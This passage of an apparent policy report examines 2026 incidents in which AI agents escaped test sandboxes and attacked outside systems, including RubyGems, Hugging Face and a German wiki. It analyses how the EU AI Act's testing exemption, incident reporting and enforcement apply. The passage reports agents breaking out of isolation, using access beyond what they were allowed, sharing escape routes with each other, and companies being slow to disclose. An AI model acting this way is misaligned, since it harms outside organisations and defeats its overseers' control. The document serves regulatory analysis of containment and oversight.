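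The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its involvement before September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the other incidents, or it knew about the attack and did not disclose it.

These two cases make it harder to treat escapes as a side effect of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI tells its cyber agents to attack software, so it isn't surprising that some attacked the wrong software. But the agents on RubyGems normally wrote reports and filled in spreadsheets.

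### Misconfigured tests and late discoveries

An agent can also reach real systems because somebody set up the test wrongly. From April, three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic discovered this in a review that it began on 23 July, and disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. SiliconANGLE says the models found a way out of an isolated sandbox, whereas *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) refers to misconfigured evaluations. In a misconfigured test, a limit the testers rely on is missing or doesn't work as they think, so the agent may have little to overcome. It may also be unable to tell that its target is real.

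The two causes can also combine. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside organisations testing its models had seen activity go beyond the intended boundaries. It blamed both the test configurations and controls and the models' growing capabilities. A weak limit may work for years and then fail when a more capable model arrives.

Two other cases came to light just as slowly. One concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the other concerns Google's Gemini model.

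| Case | When it happened | When it came to light | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | Review begun 23 July, disclosure 30 July | About three months or more |
| RubyGems, over 2,000 packages | 11–12 May | Attack noticed within a day; OpenAI's role public on 11 September | Four months |
| Google's Gemini | May | Confirmation in September | About four months |
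| German wiki, over 15,000 edits | May to July | 4 September | Nearly four months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Government told on 10 September | Twelve weeks |
| Hugging Face, about 700 agents | 8–13 July | Intrusion disclosed on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Thirteen days |

The attack on Hugging Face, which had good detection of its own, was discovered soonest. A small wiki run by volunteers has no such defences. RubyGems noticed that something was wrong but could not identify the source. Doing so quickly would have required the developer's logs.

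### What the cases show about isolation

These incidents show that a developer can't assume a sandbox is working just because nobody has reported a problem. They aren't evidence that isolation is useless, since in several of them it was incomplete from the start, and in the July test the controls shared a weak point.

Isolation is also much harder with many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the July test. If a company runs 20,000 agents and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). At OpenAI, the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

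OpenAI has responded with a plan that requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls. It is also developing a tool to stop tests quickly. If each of two layers of protection fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if both rely on the same internal service, an agent that breaches that service may get past both. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its plan, and outsiders would need to test the new layers to know whether they are independent.

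OpenAI also argues that the July test was unrepresentative because the agents lacked the safeguards in its commercial products. In the company's own preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex, cut the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. If that large improvement holds up, it is some reason to expect better behaviour from the agents customers use, though 1% of 700 agents would still be seven. Instructions also don't remove an agent's ability to do harm.

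The known cases are weak evidence of which company has the best sandboxes. Several involve OpenAI, but its agents were unusually easy to trace because about half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that pointed to the company. Agents without such names would be harder to find. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The cases also don't show how often isolation works, because people don't write incident reports about agents that stay in their sandboxes. The July test doesn't provide a failure rate either. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them, but many of the others may never have tried to get past their limits because they could solve their tasks without doing so.

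Calculating how often a sandbox fails requires knowing how many times agents tried to escape. Suppose a company reports three escapes in a million runs. The sandbox stopped almost every attempt if 100,000 agents tried to get out, but it failed more often than it worked if only five did. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would tell outsiders more about the sandbox failures, but they would also need the number of failed escape attempts to judge how well the sandboxes work.

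## Whether the Act covers agents in testing, and which incidents must be reported

Many of the agents that reached outside systems in 2026 were being tested, and some ran on models that were not for sale. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before their provider markets them or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

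The exemption saves developers a lot of pointless paperwork. A start-up that tests twenty versions of a recruitment agent on invented CVs shouldn't have to assess each one as if it were about to sell it, because a version it throws away can't harm any applicant. But this reasoning assumes that a product stays where it is developed until somebody puts it on the market, as a lift does. OpenAI's agents didn't stay there in July.

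### The argument that the Act did not reach the incidents

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that it had never released. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the research model falls outside that definition, it can't be a GPAI model with systemic risk, and the duties in Article 55 don't apply to it. Article 2(8) also exempts the test as an activity. Finally, the Act covers foreign model developers when they place models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not offered this one to anybody.

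Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He asked how it can deal with a model that nobody has marketed but that has interacted with real systems. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

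According to a summary in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the experts in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) think the Act does not apply to these incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks Article 2(8) probably exempts the attack from the Act's reporting rules. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the law does not apply to research, testing or development. They say this leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of dangerous experiments.

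Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, require mitigation and recall dangerous ones. He was describing a power to recall models "placed on the EU market", so this is compatible with the complaint he and his colleagues make about a gap for models not yet on that market.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The reply draws on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, which say that a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts that run and includes all the provider's later development of the model, before or after release.

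The guidelines are not binding, and this passage is mainly about when a changed model counts as a new one. The Act itself supports the Commission's position better. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from the "development", marketing or use of a model. Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by a model's development or use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Finally, a laboratory can't reduce the risks of training after a release, so a duty to reduce them makes sense only if it applies earlier.

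These provisions also fit a narrower reading, in which a provider that markets a model would have to show that it managed the risks during development, but one that abandons the model would have no obligations. A court could treat Article 55 as a special rule for the most dangerous models that overrides the general exemption, or it could decide that an express exemption outweighs a recital and a set of guidelines. The second outcome seems slightly more likely for a model that never reaches the market, because both Article 2(8) and the definition of a GPAI model support it.

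In other statements, the Commission claims less. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says in The New Indian Express that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

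If duties apply throughout the lifecycle, the AI Office can object to a weak sandbox while the agents are still inside it, but under the official's reading it has to wait until they get out. The official's reading also has less support in the text, because Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go wrong. The definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but such an effect isn't a condition for losing the exemption.

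### Three cases

*A released model under internal test.* Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) doesn't exempt its part in the attack, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model is marketed. OpenAI could argue that it was testing an unsold version with reduced safeguards, but the guidelines offer a good answer because they treat a provider's later versions as the same model. The Act therefore probably applied to at least part of the attack, whether or not the exemption covers the research model.

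The disputed case is an unreleased model that reaches a real server. Whether the Act covers it may depend on how the company trained it. If a research model comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the exemption would not apply. If it comes from a separate run, the Commission has to rely on the word "development" in Article 55 and on the recitals.

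Another possible argument is that Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "serious incidents" without specifying that the model involved must be one they sell, and OpenAI was already a provider of other models with systemic risk. This argument works only if Article 2(8) doesn't exclude the whole test from the Act.

*An unreleased model used only inside the company.* Suppose the American laboratory lets its staff use a new model to write the software for its chatbot. This is ordinary work, so the exemption for research and testing is a weak defence. Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others, as writing the chatbot's software arguably is. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

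If this internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the laboratory's later tests of it also lose the exemption, because they no longer come before marketing. If the staff use the model only in experiments, it is still exempt on the critics' reading, and exempt until something escapes on the official's.

### Whether an accidental escape is a real-world test

The critics' argument would fail if an escape counted as testing in real-world conditions, because Article 2(8) does not exempt such tests. MLex (2026) says it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems.

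The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions makes this argument difficult. It means temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and verify that the system complies with the Act. The attack on Hugging Face took place outside a laboratory, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, wasn't trying to collect data there, and was measuring their hacking skills rather than their compliance with the Act.

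The agents that took over the German wiki come closer to meeting the definition, because OpenAI deliberately gave them access to the real web. They still don't meet it unless OpenAI was checking whether they complied with the Act, which few developers do when they test a research agent.

The wider reading has a good policy argument behind it. Suppose one company plans to test a high-risk agent on a customer's live server, and another tests a similar agent in a badly built sandbox, from which the agent reaches the same server. The first company needs an approved plan, while the second could claim the exemption. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted to reward a company for building a bad sandbox. But the rules for real-world tests would be hard to apply to the second company, since they consist of plans and consent forms, which nobody can complete for an accident.

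The Commission could better argue that the attack fell outside the test. Article 2(8) exempts "testing" as an activity, and the testing arguably ended at the boundary of the intended environment. Similarly, permission to run experiments in a laboratory doesn't allow a chemical company to contaminate a river. Article 2(8) also requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law, so the laws on data protection and on attacks against computer systems may apply even if the AI Act does not.

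### Which harms make an incident serious

Even where the Act applies, a provider only has to report an agent's malfunction or other incident if it is serious. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of four kinds of harm.

**Death or serious harm to a person's health.** An agent that reschedules surgeries at a hospital might drop a patient from the list, and she might die while waiting. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one that "indirectly" leads to death, so it covers this case even though the agent never treated her.

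A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable in itself only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an agent shuts down a city's water pumps for two days and engineers restart them, the disruption is serious, but the company can argue that it was reversible.

**Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights** would include a recruitment agent rejecting older applicants. The Act sets no minimum scale, but the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems makes only significant, large-scale infringements reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft would probably not require a report if the agent wrongly rejected one applicant, but it might if the agent rejected a thousand.

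**Serious harm to property or the environment.** Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, under the draft, the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. It is unclear how this applies to data. If an agent copies a company's secret source code, the company may lose a lot of money, but it still has the code. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that lawmakers don't automatically treat the two as the same.

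The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI *systems*, but Article 55 requires providers of *models* to report serious incidents. This mismatch matters little for agents, because an agent is an AI system even if its developer built it for a single test. It matters more when someone steals a model's parameters. The theft is clearly important to the AI Office, but no AI system has malfunctioned, and there may not have been any harm yet.

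### The deadlines

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early-warning system. The reporting duty takes effect only when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

Article 55 already applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Its only deadline for reporting incidents is "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Code of Practice sets exact deadlines for its signatories.

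| What happened | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself out | No separate deadline | 5 days |
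| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | An incomplete first report is enough at first, with a complete one later | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

These deadlines are outer limits, since Article 73 normally requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Meta has not signed the Code, so for incident reporting it has only the general wording of Article 55 to follow.

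In both texts, the longest permitted delay runs from when the company becomes aware of the problem. If an agent attacks a server on 1 May and its developer finds out on 1 September, a report on 5 September can be on time. This is fair to a company that could not have known sooner, but it also benefits companies that don't look for problems. Article 55 partly addresses this by requiring providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, so a provider with very poor monitoring may have broken that duty even if it reports on time.

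### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report. It cites Bastians and Herbosch's article for the view that the definition arguably does not cover the attack, which is hard to reconcile with that article's conclusion.

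Nobody died or was injured. Hugging Face may count as part of Europe's digital infrastructure, but it kept operating and could repair its systems, so any disruption was probably not irreversible. If the four code repositories that the agents downloaded contained personal data or other people's protected work, the download might have infringed EU law that protects fundamental rights, though four repositories would hardly be a large-scale infringement. The cost of investigating and repairing dozens of servers could count as serious harm to property if it was high enough and "property" includes computer systems.

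Based on the definition alone, the case for a duty to report is arguable but not strong. It is stronger if cybersecurity breaches count, and Fischer and Presta note that the Commission includes them in its non-binding guidance. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. An attack on another company's production systems by about 700 agents would surely qualify. OpenAI had therefore committed to report the attack under the Code, and it probably also had a legal duty to do so under Article 55.

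This makes Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents easy to understand. The next group of agents might break into a company that has good backups and holds no personal data. If those agents run on an unreleased model from a separate training run and their developer hasn't signed the Code, the developer could dispute both that the Act applies and that the incident is serious.

OpenAI appears to have met the five-day deadline in July, when it made its role public a day after discovering it. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public. This doesn't prove that either company was required to report. A company may choose to tell its regulator before the news becomes public, and the Commission has said that a report is not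 an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

### What OpenAI reported about the wiki and RubyGems

The record for the other incidents is much less clear. After researchers revealed the German wiki case in September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Next Web and Infobae. He did not say when it arrived. The date matters because OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. If it had known for three weeks when the researchers published, any applicable deadline in the Code had already passed, and a report sent after publication would have been late.

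Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, contradicts this account by listing the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI did not report. Regnier, as quoted by Infobae, mentions an incident report from OpenAI without naming the incident, which may explain the disagreement. Two outlets understood him to mean the wiki, and the context supports that reading.

A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report. Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report "required under the AI Act". That goes further than Euractiv, which notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

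Closing registrations for four days inconvenienced RubyGems and cost it money, but it was probably not serious harm under Article 3(49). The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the malicious packages better. OpenAI has said it could not confirm that its agents tried to exploit security flaws. If it could not, the company may have thought it had nothing to report, although by then it had confirmed that its agents had used the platform.

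If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, its silence about RubyGems is hard to explain by the amount of harm. The wiki was dormant, and The Next Web found no measurable damage there, while RubyGems is a working service that many programmers rely on. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incidents" narrowly, which would explain its silence about RubyGems but not a report about the wiki.

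The Commission can't easily fill these gaps itself. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon in November that it had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* adds that on 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models caused them. Virkkunen also said companies must always report an incident, but the Act requires this only for serious ones, which allows a company to leave cases out.

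### Near misses and small harms

An incident is serious under Article 3(49) only if it leads to harm. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox, finds a hospital's server, guesses the password and reaches the ventilator controls. It then discovers that the server has nothing to do with its task and leaves without changing anything. If it saw no personal data, the developer could reasonably conclude that no serious incident occurred. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches might still apply, but only if the developer has signed the Code and considers the breach serious.

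Engineers call an escape that causes no harm a near miss, and it can be as informative as an accident. If one escape in fifty causes a reportable harm, there will be 49 harmless escapes on average before the first harmful one. Each of them might have revealed the same weak password or faulty network control that allowed the harmful escape.

The Code does not require a separate incident report for a near miss. A near miss can still be a reason for a provider to reassess its model, and if it is connected to a serious incident, data about it can belong in the report on that incident.

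GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers in the EU and in American states extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering incidents at those stages would also settle the dispute over Article 2(8), at least for reporting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which is mainly about American law, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that loss of control and model theft should be reportable even if nobody is harmed. They object to laws that make reporting depend on facts only an investigation could establish, since reports are meant to produce that information.

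If every blocked connection led to a report, the important reports would be hard to find. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see many odd events, and the AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. That seems workable, because companies can search their records in bulk. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access. The AI Office could handle a quarterly summary of such a review.

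Harms that are too small to report individually are a related problem. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. If 700 agents each do €200 of damage to a different website, the total is €140,000, but no single site has suffered serious harm. When all the agents belong to one developer, an authority can reasonably add the damage together, since the Act includes harm that an incident causes indirectly. Adding it together is much harder if the agents come from five developers and the damage results from how they reacted to each other. Each developer would see only its own share and might honestly consider it trivial.

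The Commission does not appear to have issued new guidance on these questions since October. The late November digest in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and a draft template on fundamental rights. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still considered the duty to report unclear. The Commission could explain when it regards a breach as serious and when it thinks a test is no longer exempt. It couldn't add near misses to the definition in Article 3(49), which only the EU's legislators can change.

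## Whether regulators can act as fast as agents do

A report about an escaped agent helps only if an authority can act on it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers through its AI Office, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

### The Commission's powers

The Act gives the Commission four powers over model providers. In order of force, they are:

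- Information requests (Article 91). The Commission can demand any information it needs to check whether a provider meets its duties. Mondaq explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers.
- Evaluations (Article 92). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. The 2024 text also lets the Commission ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code.
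- Measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Fines (Article 101). A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation may have to pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is therefore €600 million. The 7% ceiling that some press reports give applies to prohibited practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) correctly gives 7% for the new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual nudes.

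Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures from a provider, but a provider that refuses risks a fine, so these requests work much like orders. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can demand mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can have a model restricted or withdrawn without that step where necessary and appropriate.

Withdrawing a model would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because withdrawal cuts off European customers and the agents were working in OpenAI's own test. The Commission also can't use physical force. According to research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, it can punish a company for refusing to cooperate but needs national authorities for anything coercive.

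### Who supervises an agent

The Digital Omnibus amended Article 75 so that the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise the rest.

If the American laboratory sells its own recruitment agent, the AI Office can examine the model and the agent together. A new Article 75a lets the office inspect the laboratory's premises and interview people. If the French company builds the agent on the laboratory's model instead, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office the model.

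This split can delay an investigation. For example, a new version of the model might make the French company's agent start rejecting older nurses. The national authority can demand the company's documents and logs, but the problem comes from a model that the company didn't make. Under the 2024 text, if the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it.

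The French company can also complain to the AI Office, for example if the laboratory has told it too little about the model. According to Mondaq, a complaint can give the Office a factual basis for a formal request, but it does not decide anything.

National authorities do have one tool that could work quickly. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's general market surveillance rules sometimes let them ask online service providers to restrict access to the interface through which customers reach an AI system. Within hours, that could stop an agent that depends on a remote model, if the authority already knew about the problem and the company running the interface cooperated.

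Neither authority has much power over the companies that make an agent's tools, such as a payment service or a browser extension. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that these companies are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, and that the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, an issue that has little to do with agents. The others went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security.

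Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen described these safety requests to the Act's scientific panel on 9 October. They cover security, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring of how people use the models. One security question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, that is, in working technical sandboxes. The Act has no general rule requiring companies to have these.

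On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks by their agents. Euronews reported the following week that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. "Investigating" may be a little strong. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the first steps are always information requests and that the Commission can also open investigations. This suggests that the Commission had not formally opened one.

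The scientific panel also discussed the incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, along with how well people can still monitor new models, according to a European Commission page. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that, besides advising, the panel can issue an alert by a simple majority of its members, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model and request measures. The panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

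By 9 November, all the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

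By early December, the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, a measure or a fine over any of the incidents. That is not unusually slow for an authority that received its powers in August. It needs evidence that would survive a court challenge, and it had learned of some of the incidents only from the press.

### Staff and access to models

Figures for the size of the AI Office vary. The New Indian Express gave about 125 staff in October, while a Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. By any of these counts, the Office is much smaller than the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they proposed 100 people for the safety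 unit alone and 200 for implementing the whole Act.

AP reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares describes 38 posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Recruitment is hard partly because of pay. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
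| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

The figures for the companies come from websites where employees report their own pay, so they are less reliable than the official ones. But even the British government offers far higher pay than the Commission. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs for tests, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

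Regulators may also wait a long time for access to a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, following American export-control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Before August, the Commission could not compel access. It can now threaten a fine, but if American law forbade Anthropic to share a model, the company would have to break one law or the other. A court might hesitate to uphold a fine for obeying an American order.

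### How long each step takes

Advanced AI can create the code for a cyberattack "in just minutes or hours", according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The table compares this speed with what happened after the attack on Hugging Face and with the other enforcement steps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A model creates a cyber exploit | Minutes or hours |
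| Agents act during the attack on Hugging Face | One recorded action every 22 seconds on average |
| Agents remain inside Hugging Face's systems | About two and a half days |
| The developer discovers that its agents have got out | 11 days at OpenAI in July; about three months or more at Anthropic |
| The developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach | Up to 5 days after becoming aware of it, under the Code of Practice |
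| The Commission sends its first requests to leading providers | About five and a half weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role |
| The Commission sends its further questions about the incidents | 15 weeks after the disclosure |
| The Commission decides on a measure or fine | No decision announced more than four months after the disclosure |
| The EU passes a new law | Over three years for the AI Act, and two more until the Commission could enforce the rules for models |

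At the pace of the attack, the agents could have taken about 150,000 more actions between OpenAI's disclosure and the first information requests.

Discovering an incident can take longer than anything the law requires of the company afterwards. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic, and until then a regulator had nothing to react to.

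### Whether slow law can stop fast agents

These durations suggest a simple argument that the law can't stop the harm agents do. Agents do harm within minutes, while legal tools take days to years, and a tool that is slower than a harm can't stop it.

The claim about minutes is true of many single actions. An agent can delete a database or send out a confidential file before anybody reads the log. But the attack on Hugging Face took days and had warning signs. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had two weeks to stop the test before the break-in, which was enough time for people to act. Other harms are slower still. If a recruitment agent gradually comes to favour graduates of two nursing schools, the damage builds up over months, and an ordinary inspection could find it.

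Safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities, but "this is not only a question of speed", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, worries that agents will learn to understand safeguards and plan around them, a difficulty that a faster regulator would still have.

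Legal tools are mostly as slow as the argument assumes, but not always. On 2 December, the day the ban on AI-generated intimate images began to apply, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to send Google, Apple and Meta questions about apps that generate them. But it had known the date for months, and the ban is easy to understand. Legislators can also move quickly. The Digital Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, although it mainly postponed duties.

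Regulators who act slowly can still prevent fast harms by requiring safeguards in advance. A fire inspector, for example, can require sprinklers that start within seconds of a fire. Similarly, the Act can make a provider build network limits, spending caps and stop mechanisms before it sells an agent. A spending cap blocks a payment as quickly as the agent can attempt it. After an incident, a fine can't undo the harm, but it can give other companies a reason to be more careful.

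### What prevention and deterrence need

This reply is strongest for released models with systemic risk. Their providers have had to assess and mitigate such risks since August 2025, and the Commission can now fine them if they don't. Even an information request can help, because a company that must state in writing whether its models can break out of their environments, and risks a fine for a misleading answer, has a good reason to check.

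The Commission says the rules are working because companies have had to hand over information. Its spokesman gave no details, according to The New Indian Express, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has improved its sandboxes as a result.

Deterrence depends on how likely a fine is as well as on its size. A company with a turnover of €20 billion might save €30 million a year by omitting a second layer of network controls. If the omission carries a 5% annual chance of a €60 million fine, the expected cost is €3 million a year, well below the saving. Even with the maximum fine of €600 million, the company would break even (0.05 × €600 million = €30 million). The calculation leaves out lost customers and claims for damages, which may matter more than the fine.

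Touzet of SaferAI also told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Six months from August is early February 2027. Uuk reports that in November, The Future Society and other organisations asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers claim about their models, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

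According to an AFP article in The New Indian Express, an EU official said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, US President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. If AI companies conclude that large fines are politically impossible, the maximum fine in Article 101 will not deter them much.

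Most of the known 2026 incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, so it is unclear from them whether fines deter companies. But the incidents show that a fine depends on somebody discovering the breach. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Prevention fails when a company has no duty yet or can't tell what its duty requires. The high-risk rules on resilience, logging and stop buttons don't apply to recruitment agents until December 2027, and providers still lack most of the standards that would explain them. Even then, the rules mostly won't cover coding agents. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, its developer can argue that the research exemption applies. In all these cases, faster regulators would make little difference because the law does not yet require controls that act quickly.

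### Guidance on agents

Guidance is the easiest remedy to adopt because it doesn't need a new law. The Commission could clarify the exemption for testing and say that reducing the risk of loss of control normally requires logs that the agent can't alter and independent layers of network control.

Scientists proposed a stricter rule in an open letter in October. They said developers should contain models with hacking abilities by strong means, including disconnecting them from the internet, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. InfoCom reports that the letter has 499 signatures and treats disconnection as the initial default. The scientists also asked developers to limit what a model may do if it stays connected. Disconnection works however fast an agent acts, since nobody has to notice an attack and react. It would make an agent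 that shops or books travel useless, but it suits a test of hacking skills well.

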